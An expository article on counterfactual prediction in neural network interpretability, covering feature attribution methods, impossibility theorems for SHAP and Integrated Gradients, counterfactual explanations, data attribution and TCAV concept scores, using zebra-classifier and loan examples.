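# Counterfactual prediction as a way to understand neural networks, from concepts to training data

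## What a counterfactual prediction about a model is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does a useful job, such as naming what a photograph shows. There can be billions of these values, and reading them gives almost no idea why a particular input leads to a particular output. A common way to understand the network better is to ask what it would have done if something had been different. A counterfactual prediction is an answer to such a question that someone works out without making the change.

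Researchers predict the effects of changing a network's input, its internal parts or its training data, mostly in separate communities. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a fragmented field in which similar ideas have different names. It argues that the methods differ mainly in what they vary, and much less in technique.

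### The parts of a network

An image classifier takes in a photo as a long list of numbers for the colours of its pixels and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results, called its activations for that photo, to the next layer. Many layers in image networks consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture and produces large activations wherever a certain local pattern occurs, such as an edge at some angle. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each possible class (zebra, horse, lorry), and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer.

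The weights come from training. The training set is a collection of photos with correct labels, and the loss is a number that measures how far the network's output on a photo is from the correct label. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a finished network. It usually starts from random weights and then, a few examples at a time, shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction by computing a gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss would change if each weight grew by a tiny amount. Gradients can also be computed for other quantities, such as the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which that logit would change as each pixel value grows.

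### Four questions about a zebra

The zebra, a stock example in this field, comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which examines how much a classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes. Suppose a trained classifier receives a photo of a zebra in dry grass, and "zebra" gets the highest logit. Someone who wants to know why could ask at least four questions.

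*What if these pixels were different?* This question is about changing individual numbers in the input. To answer it, we paint a grey square over the animal's flank and run the edited photo through the network, which takes a fraction of a second.

A counterfactual can also change a concept, meaning a property that people can name, as in "What if the animal had no stripes?" This is harder than changing chosen pixels, because no fixed list of pixels is "the stripes" and many different stripeless animals could replace the zebra. Someone has to make the altered photo, or else alter the network's activations and argue that this removes the stripes. Text poses the same problem. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) wanted pairs of restaurant reviews that differ in one concept, such as service quality, and agree in everything else. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so the researchers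 paid people to write them, expanding 2,299 original reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. They could then run a model on both reviews in a pair and compare the actual change in its output with the change that an explanation method had predicted.

The question "What if this filter were off?" changes a component of the network. Switching a component off, or ablating it, usually means setting its weights to zero and running the same photo again. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) caution that ablating a component is not the same as removing it. The later layers now receive activations unlike the ones they were trained on. The answer therefore describes a trained network with one filter disabled, which may behave quite differently from a network that never had the filter.

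*What if the savannah photos had been left out of training?* Perhaps most zebras in the training set stand on savannah, and the classifier's answer depends partly on the grass. This question changes the training set, so we have to retrain from scratch without those photos, rather than edit the finished network, and then give the new network the original photo. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the result of retraining as a random quantity. A precise question has to fix the random choices or ask about the average over them.

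The answer to each question is one number, such as a logit or a loss. The model output function maps the thing changed to that number. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the pixel question belongs to feature attribution, the filter question to component attribution and the savannah question to data attribution. The stripes question is harder to place because stripes are a property of the input but not one of the units in which the network receives it. This mismatch causes much of the trouble with concept explanations.

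### The model and the world

All four questions are about the model. A question about the world would be whether this zebra would have suffered more fly bites without its stripes. Nobody can check that for the animal in the photo, because it has only ever lived with stripes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the standard statement, that we can never observe the outcome for a single unit both with and without the change. Claims like this therefore need comparisons between different animals, and assumptions that make those comparisons fair.

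A trained network has no such problem. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the activations and output are fully determined once the input and the change to the network are fixed. We can run the same photo with the filter on and with it off, and observe both outcomes for the same unit. We can also record every activation along the way. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts this with the position of researchers who study living brains.

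A claim about how a model would respond to different inputs is easily mistaken for a claim about the world. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose automated system rejects a loan application. The applicant learns that the system would have accepted her if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. This is a claim about the model, and the bank can check it by entering the new figures. In the same example, she might also get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This second prediction could be just as true of the model, but it would have no bearing on whether she can repay. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) makes the general point that the relation between the inputs and the system's decision is correct by definition, but does not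 capture how salary and debts affect each other in the world, or whether they lead anyone to default.

Models also ease an old difficulty in philosophy. On the account that Freiesleben takes from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the possible world closest to ours among those where S holds. Lewis admitted that closeness was the weak spot. When a grey square is placed on a photo, there is little doubt about which world is closest, since every other pixel and every weight stays the same. The difficulty remains for the zebra without stripes, because the closest alternative could be a white zebra, a brown one or a horse.

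Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more cautious about what such runs establish. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder to sort questions into three levels. The lowest is associations (is this filter usually active on zebra photos?), the next is interventions (does switching it off lower the zebra logit on average?), and the highest is counterfactuals about a single case (would switching it off have changed the answer for this photo?). They hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems to contradict Asiaee. The conflict is mostly about scope. A run shows what one exact edit does to one output, as Joshi and colleagues grant in their worked example, but not what happens on other photos or whether an edit to the activations really was an edit to "stripes".

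They also reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength largely by verbs such as "encodes", so that figure reflects loose wording at least as much as mistaken findings.

### Why predict what one could run

To run a counterfactual is to make the change and record the output, which is what researchers mean by an intervention. To predict it is to get the number some other way. The gradient offers a cheap method. If $f(x)$ is the zebra logit for photo $x$, and $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, then

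$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta .$$

That is, one multiplies each pixel's change by its rate and adds up the results. Say the logit is 8.0 and the sum for the grey square comes to −1.5. The prediction is 6.5. If the actual run gives 3.9, the prediction was off by 2.6, and the likely reason is that a gradient describes tiny changes while a grey square is a large one. (The figures are invented.)

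We don't need to predict the effect of a single grey square, because testing it takes almost no compute. Retraining takes much more. For *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. Each network took 17 seconds on one graphics chip. They report that a machine with eight such chips can train 40,000 networks a day, so the job takes about a week on one machine. The largest current models are too expensive to retrain just to learn what a few thousand documents contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and says that on recent trends the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

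The number of possible changes is an obstacle even when each run takes little compute. Shah and colleagues count 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Switching them off one at a time is feasible, but there are about 258 million pairs. The number of possible sets of filters has 6,840 digits, so nobody will ever run most of the possible experiments.

Even someone who had the results of every possible ablation might not understand the network any better. Shah and colleagues note that the question of how the components combine to give an output already has a trivial answer, the network's own computation written out in full, which they call correct but not satisfying. They want a surrogate, a much simpler function that gives roughly the same results. For the ResNet-50, they ran 100,000 random ablations for each photo and fitted a rule with one score per filter. The rule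 predicts the output by adding a constant to the scores of all the filters still switched on. It covers sets of filters that no one has tried, and it shows which filters matter for the photo, which is hard to see in a list of 100,000 results. The rule is only approximately right, so one has to measure how close its predictions are to the real outputs.

### The three parts of a prediction task

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give a general form for all this. They were responding to evidence that many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and their remedy begins with stating exactly what an explanation has to get right. In their formulation an explanation is a surrogate, and the task it performs has three parts:

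- the set of questions the surrogate must answer, together with how often each one comes up;
- the form the surrogate may take, for instance a sum of scores;
- the measure of error, which compares the surrogate's answer with the true one.

In symbols, the quality of an explanation $e$ is its average error

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[\,D\big(q(\mathcal{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\,\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn from the distribution $\mu$, and $q(\mathcal{C})$ is its true answer for the system $\mathcal{C}$. The surrogate's answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the gap between the two answers. Among explanations of the permitted form, the best has the lowest average error. Méloux and colleagues write this for a trained network and its inputs, but it extends to the savannah question if the system also includes the learning algorithm. Here is one way to fill in the terms for the zebra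 questions, though other choices are possible in every row.

| What changes | Questions asked | Form of the surrogate | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Random patches of one photo turned grey | One score per patch, added up | Squared gap between predicted and actual logit |
| Concept | Zebra photos paired with stripeless versions | A predicted change in the logits for each photo | Distance between predicted and actual change |
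| Component | Random 5% of the filters set to zero | One score per filter, added up | Correlation between predicted and actual outputs |
| Training set | Random halves of the training photos | One score per training photo, added up | Squared gap, averaged over retrained networks |

The choice of questions deserves more attention than it usually gets. Asiaee discusses tests that replace some of a network's internal values with values from a run on another input, swapping each one with probability $p$. The test is mild at $p = 0.1$ and severe at $p = 0.5$, and a surrogate that does well on the mild test may fail the severe one, so changing $p$ changes the claim under test. Calling an explanation "90% faithful" means little without knowing which changes were tested. The measure of error matters too, because a surrogate can rank outcomes perfectly, and so have a high rank correlation, while getting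 the size of every outcome wrong.

### Other inputs and other training sets

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) open *MAGIC*, a paper on a new data attribution method, by describing counterfactual prediction as a fundamental problem in building machine learning systems. They draw a parallel between interpretability techniques, which predict how a model behaves under counterfactual inputs, and data attribution, which predicts how it would behave after training on a different dataset.

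For predictions about training data, a dataset is a list of weights $w$, one for each available example, where a weight of zero leaves the example out. (These are separate from the weights inside the network.) The learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ turns $w$ into a trained model, and a measurement $\phi$ turns the model into a number, so the model output function is $f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w))$. A predictive data attribution is any explicit function $\hat f$ that is fast to compute and approximates $f$. The same definition describes a prediction about inputs if a photo $x$ replaces the dataset $w$ and the trained network stays fixed.

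Their introduction covers the input half in a single clause and cites only the paper by Kim and colleagues for it. That paper introduced TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which scores a concept by the share of a class's photos whose logit for that class would rise if a layer's activations moved a tiny step towards the concept. Kim and colleagues call TCAV a global perturbation method, which supports that reading. But a share of photos is not an output of the network, and no single run produces a number to compare it with. When Méloux and colleagues fit concept methods such as TCAV into their own scheme, they list the error as a mismatch in sensitivities, such as directional derivatives. Whether a TCAV score predicts what the classifier would do with a stripeless zebra still needs testing, and the test has to start from how the score is computed.

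## Input features: what attribution scores do and do not predict

Feature attribution methods give each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to the output. People tend to read these scores as predictions. If the grass in the zebra photo scores highly, they expect the zebra logit to fall when the grass is removed. Predictions about input features are the easiest to check, because anyone who can run the model can also edit its input. Whether they hold depends on the method, and for two of the most popular methods there is a proof that the scores can be useless for predicting the effect of small changes.

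### How four methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, already familiar from the grey-square example. For feature $i$ of an input $x$ it is

$$\text{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and it predicts the effect of a tiny change in that feature. The score alone does not show how quickly the prediction gets worse as the change grows.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that the gradient can be zero for a feature that plainly matters. Their example is a network with one input. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although an input of 0 would have given a different output. As a prediction about small changes, the zero is correct. But they want a score that covers the whole distance from a baseline, which is a reference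 input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

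The scores of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This total gives the exact effect of replacing the entire input with the baseline, though running the model twice would give the same information. Individual scores are harder to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Yet resetting only the second number to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its score does not predict the effect of that change. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ also means that, with a black baseline, every fully black pixel scores zero regardless of how the network uses it, including the pixels in a zebra's black stripes.

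*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the model's average output over the data, then reveals the input's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. When features interact, these changes depend on the order, so a feature's SHAP score is its average change over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values, a term from game theory. For the smaller of 1 and 3, again with zeros as the baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second number is revealed. Each number comes second in half the orders, so each scores 0.5, although resetting either one alone would lower the output by 1. Because a SHAP score is an average over orders, no single edit to the input has to change the output by that amount.

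SHAP also needs a rule for features that it has not revealed yet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two common rules. The first fills in values from reference inputs regardless of the known features, and the second averages over inputs that share the known features. The two agree only when the features are independent of each other. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores postcode, but people in some postcodes earn more. The second rule gives postcode a score because learning the postcode changes the output we should expect, even though changing only the postcode on the application form would not change the model's output.

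LIME is closest to a surrogate in the sense of the previous section. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide a photo into patches of similar pixels, turn random sets of patches grey and run the classifier on each altered photo. They then fit a weighted sum to the results, counting photos closer to the original more heavily. A patch's weight is its score, which predicts how much the output would fall if that patch turned grey, on average over altered photos near the original. Users can check how well the sum fits the sampled photos. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the fit may be poor if the model is far from linear even near the photo, and that no choice of patches can explain a classifier that calls sepia photos "retro".

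### Two models with the same score

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if an input's scores always add up to the model's output on that input minus its output on the baseline (or its average output over the baselines, if there are several). A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The gradient is not complete, and LIME's usual settings do not guarantee completeness.

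The theorem is about local counterfactual behaviour, meaning how the output responds when a feature moves a little from its current value. An example with one feature $t$, where the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, shows most of the idea. The first model is $f(t) = t$. The second, $g$, rises linearly from 0 at $t = 0$ to 2 at $t = 0.5$, then falls linearly to 1 at $t = 1$.

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
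| Output at the baseline, $t = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, $t = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Score under any complete method | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | −2 |
| Output if $t$ drops to 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

There is only one feature, so completeness requires its score to be the whole difference between the two outputs, which is 1 for both models. Suppose someone sees only this score and has to say whether a small drop in $t$ would lower the output. The right answer is yes for $f$ and no for $g$. If they say yes with probability $p$, they are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These success rates add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin. The gradient gives the right answer for both models, because it is positive for $f$ and negative for $g$.

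Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Take any model $h$ and add a function $r$ that depends only on feature $i$ and has the same value at the input as at the baseline. By completeness, the scores for $r$ add up to zero. Integrated Gradients, and SHAP under the first rule for missing features, give zero to any feature that a function ignores, so every feature other than $i$ scores zero, and feature $i$ must too. By linearity, $h + r$ has the same scores as $h$. But $r$ can have any slope near the input, so adding it can reverse how the output responds to small changes in feature $i$ without changing any score.

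This argument only works if $h + r$ is a model we could actually be given. The theorem therefore assumes what Bilodeau and colleagues call a moderately rich class of models, in which a model's behaviour close to the input can vary while its behaviour further away compensates. Functions made of enough straight pieces meet this condition, and neural networks meet it easily. A standard network unit, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two ReLUs are enough to build $g$, as $4\,\text{ReLU}(t) - 6\,\text{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$. The baseline must also lie outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about, to leave room for the compensating piece.

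Linear models are an exception because their slope is the same everywhere, including between the baseline and the input. Lundberg and Lee show that, for independent features, the SHAP score in a linear model is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Anyone who knows this difference can divide the score by it to recover the weight, unless the difference is zero.

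The gradient's accuracy is also limited to small changes. If we extend $g$'s slope of −2 from the input back to the baseline, we predict an output of 3, but the true output is 0. The complete methods predict this change exactly.

### How much this matters in practice

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that models like $g$ exist in the class, but not how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on practical tasks, such as recourse, which means finding which way to change a feature to get a better outcome, and detecting spurious features, which a model should not rely on. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing on these tasks too. These results are stronger evidence against everyday use than the theorem is, although they can't settle how the methods do on every task.

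Their remedy is to decide on the task first and then query the model repeatedly. Someone who wants to know whether a small drop in $t$ lowers the output can run the model at $t = 0.9$ and check. With many features and a range of possible changes, this requires sampling far more inputs, and the number of runs can grow well beyond the 20 to 300 network calls that Sundararajan and colleagues report for Integrated Gradients. The extra runs could matter for a large model, though they hardly matter for a small classifier.

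In the terms of the previous section, this remedy replaces prediction with intervention, but it doesn't rule out prediction in general. Someone could fit a surrogate to a sample of the changes they care about and test it on other changes of the same kind, as Shah and colleagues did when they switched off random sets of filters. The theorem doesn't rule out such a method, because the method need not be complete and linear and can use model outputs other than the ones that determine the total score.

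### What the scores are for

Defenders of SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fairly reply that neither method was proposed as a way to predict the effects of small changes to an input. Lundberg and Lee present SHAP scores as explaining how to get from a model's average output to its output for a particular input. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution relative to a baseline and describe it as assigning credit or blame for an output. They propose using it to debug networks, extract rules from them, and show a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

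Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms, which are properties like completeness that a good method ought to have, because they could not find an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an artefact of editing the input. For example, if the output drops when we change the highest-scoring pixels, the scores may have been right, or the edited image may be unlike anything in the training data. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) continues this approach and argues that axioms can narrow the possible methods until the scores accurately track each feature's contribution.

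This defence works as long as "contribution" means a share of the distance from the baseline, but few people look at a highlighted scan to learn about shares. The doctor will probably conclude that the recommendation would have been different without the highlighted region, and the axioms do not guarantee that counterfactual claim. Sundararajan and colleagues encourage this reading to some extent, since they justify the baseline by saying that people assign blame by imagining the cause absent. In the example with the smaller of two numbers, imagining the second number absent leads to a different conclusion than its score does. They compare their result for that example with Shapley's equal split and conclude that preferring one of the two is somewhat subjective. The question of what the model would do has an objective answer, which we can find by running the model.

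Sarpong and Commey propose that studies should always report the baseline and the other choices behind their scores. That would prevent some misreadings, but it would not have helped with $f$ and $g$, where the scores match even though we know the baseline.

### Asking for the smallest change

All of these scores measure how the features affect the output. One can also start with the output one wants and look for changes to the features that would produce it. The rejected loan applicant of the previous section may not care what each item on the form contributed, only what would have got her the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They were writing about European data protection law, and wanted to help people understand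 a decision, contest it or do better next time without having to understand how the model works internally.

A forward question fixes the change and asks for the output. This inverse question fixes the output, $y'$, and asks for the closest input $x'$ that produces it. Wachter and colleagues find that input by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises distance from the original input $x$. They start from a random $x'$, adjust it to reduce the sum, and keep raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. They repeat this from several starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

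Each answer contains a forward prediction that is easy to check. The claim that no smaller change would do is harder to verify, since the search may have missed one. Which change is smallest also depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what changes to each student's data would give an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48. With ordinary squared distance and race restricted to its two valid codes, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. When they kept the same network but divided each change by how much that feature typically varies and added up the absolute values, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the LSAT score fell to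 32.4.

For the black students in their examples, the second method also changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's output depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still matter even if the nearest counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because other changes can produce the same output.

### Why the smallest change to an image is noise

On photos, this search usually returns something useless, a picture that looks identical to the original but that the network puts in another class. Computer security researchers already knew such pictures as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe the smallest such change as "a counterfactual by a different name".

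The reason is mostly the number of pixels. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 200,000 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each number ranges from 0 to 1 and that moving any one of them across its full range would change the "horse" logit by only 0.01. If we shift every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the logit, each shift contributes almost nothing. But the gradient formula adds up all 200,000 contributions and predicts a rise of nearly 8. Turning the zebra into an actual horse would require large changes to thousands of pixels. The noisy image is much closer to the original in pixel values, so a search for the closest image that flips the prediction finds the noise.

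The result is true of the network, which does change its answer, but it's a poor explanation because a camera wouldn't produce the altered picture. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must describe a world that is possible as well as close, and that the method is not reliable for natural images without a better way to characterise them.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) restricts the search with a generative model, a second network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The method finds the list that best reproduces the original photo, then uses gradients to adjust it until the classifier changes its output. The counterfactual is the image generated from the adjusted list. In one test, a classifier mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0 and gave "6" a probability of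 only 0.15. The generative model's first copy of the digit was imperfect, and this alone raised the probability to 0.27. Over 1,000 steps, the search then lengthened the stroke at the top left, and the probability rose to 0.70. A person can see what changed and why it might matter. However, the counterfactual depends on two networks, and the search can only find images that the generative model can produce.

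For photos of faces, Goldwasser and Hooker also score attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. They train a predictor for each attribute and subtract its output on the original from its output on the counterfactual. These scores measure what the search changed. If the search adds both a smile and lipstick, the scores don't show how much each affects the classifier. Measuring that requires making each change alone.

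### Equally accurate models can need different changes

In June 2026, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues reported in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* that two models which are equally good at a task often do not give similar counterfactuals. They took networks that other researchers had trained and used them as fixed encoders, which turn each image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. After training a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings, they moved each example's embedding towards the second most likely class, within a fixed distance and number of steps, and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

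On handwritten digits, classifiers built on two different encoders differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in flip rate. For film reviews, two language encoders with the same accuracy to two decimal places differed by 19 points in flip rate. Part of these gaps might come from the encoders, because the same distance may be a large step in one embedding and a small one in another. To avoid that problem, Gemou and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the linear classifier from different random starting weights. The flip rate still varied substantially, while accuracy hardly changed.

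The search altered embeddings rather than actual pictures or reviews, so the flip rates cannot be read as rates for realistic edits. The variation arises because accuracy depends on which side of the class boundary each test example falls, and many boundaries put nearly all the examples on the right side while passing at different distances from each one. In the same way, $f$ and $g$ agree at 0 and at 1 but differ everywhere in between. A bank that retrains its loan model would have to recompute its counterfactual explanations, even if the new model is exactly as accurate, because an income of £45,000 may no longer be enough for a loan.

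## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Scores for single pixels don't show how much stripes matter to a zebra classifier, so Kim and colleagues look for the concept in one of the network's layers. We can treat a photo's activations at that layer as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per activation. If photos of striped things gather in one part of this space, some direction leads towards them, and TCAV takes its tiny step in that direction.

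### How to compute the score

The user chooses a layer and collects photos that show the concept, plus random photos for comparison. For stripes, the concept photos could show shirts, fences and fabrics. They don't have to be related to zebras or come from the training set. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search.

The user then runs these photos through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer, written $a(x)$ for photo $x$. Next, the user trains a linear classifier, a small separate model, to tell the concept photos from the random ones by their activations. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and labels the photo "striped" if the total passes a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a flat boundary in the space of activations. The concept activation vector, or CAV,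 is the vector $v$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

The next step uses photos of the class, here zebras. Let $h(a)$ be the zebra logit that the remaining layers compute from the activations $a$. The sensitivity of photo $x$ to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(a(x)+\epsilon v)-h(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a(x))\cdot v ,$$

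which is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations start to move along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photos $X$ for which this rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X : S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}.$$

Any two sets of photos, even random ones, produce a vector, so a single score could be meaningless. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random photos, typically 500 times, to get a new CAV and score each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a direction with no consistent effect. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test filtered it out. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that the released code instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random photos, so it doesn't assume that random directions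 average 0.5. Both versions test whether a score is repeatable, so an average of 0.52 can pass if the scores vary little from run to run.

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier on one concept against the other, instead of against random photos, and call the result a relative CAV. With more than two concepts, the comparison set contains all the others, so stripes can be trained against a mixture of dots and meshes. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras. A step along the relative CAV for stripes leads away from dots and meshes as well as towards stripes. A high relative score could therefore mean that stripes raise the zebra logit, that dots or meshes lower it, or both.

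### A layer with two neurons

Suppose a layer has just two neurons, the units that each produce one activation, and the rest of the network multiplies their activations together, so that $h(a) = a_1a_2$. Suppose also that the linear classifier has given us the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient of a product is $(a_2, a_1)$, because the product grows at rate $a_2$ when $a_1$ grows and at rate $a_1$ when $a_2$ grows. The sensitivity is therefore $S = 0.6a_2 + 0.8a_1$. Here are four inputs from the class:

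| Activations | Logit | Derivative along the CAV | Actual change after a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | +1.88 |
| (1, −2) | −2 | −0.4 | +0.08 |
| (−1, 3) | −3 | 1.0 | +1.48 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | +2.68 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. But adding the whole CAV to the activations raises the logit for all four inputs. At $(1, -2)$ the new activations are $(1.6, -1.2)$, and their product is −1.92, which is 0.08 higher than before.

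The signs differ because the logit is nonlinear. A step of length $t$ along the CAV changes the logit by $tS + 0.48t^2$. The squared term hardly matters for a tiny step, but at $(1, -2)$ it outweighs the linear term once $t$ passes about 0.83. A full step in the opposite direction leads to $(0.4, -2.8)$ and raises the logit by 0.88, to −1.12. So for this input, the logit rises after a full step either towards or away from the concept, which cannot be represented by a single sign.

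### Evidence that the scores track the network

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that the concept "red" scored highly for fire engines, "stripes" for zebras and "huskies" for dogsleds. The concept "female" scored highly for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. These results are plausible, but that is not enough to confirm them, because many explanations of networks with random weights are plausible too.

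A better test requires knowing beforehand how much a network relies on a concept. For such a test, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, the caption always named the right class. At a noise level of 0.3, a random word replaced the correct caption on 30% of the photos. A network could learn to classify by the caption, the picture or both. The researchers then tested each network on photos without captions, reasoning that its accuracy would stay high only if it had learned to use the picture.

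For cabs, accuracy on these photos and the TCAV score for the picture concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose with the noise level. Here Kim and colleagues come close to checking TCAV against a real change to the input. The agreement is loose, since the TCAV score is a share of positive derivatives, not an accuracy, and the results show only that the two are high together or rise together over four networks. The captions and pictures were also much easier to separate than, say, the stripes and the shape of a zebra.

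Another experiment used the same networks to test saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its attribution score. Fifty people looked at maps from two methods, one of them Integrated Gradients, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so we don't know whether those would have helped.

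Schrouff and colleagues, including Kim, later did show people concept scores. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images as a zebra. Participants without any explanation were right 69% of the time. Those who saw concept scores for the zebra class as a whole were right 65% of the time, so these scores did not help and may have hurt slightly. A third group, which also saw concept scores for each image, was right 82% of the time. The study used a modified score that takes magnitude into account and covered only one class, but it suggests that a class-wide score, the only kind TCAV gives, is little use for predicting what a network will do with a particular photo.

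Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, the score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. The weight it gave them may well have caused the errors, but nobody altered the aneurysms in the images to check.

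### Small and large effects count the same

Every photo with a positive derivative counts equally towards the score, whether the logit would rise steeply or hardly at all. If we divided every logit in the two-neuron example by a thousand, the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could also use the sizes of the derivatives, but they chose signs because a share is easy to interpret across a whole class.

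One drawback is that concepts with strong and weak effects can get similar TCAV scores. For the "basketball" class of an image classifier, Schrouff and colleagues found scores of 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender. When they measured the size of the effects, the ball had the largest and the hoop the second largest, while race and gender were indistinguishable from random directions. They add that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

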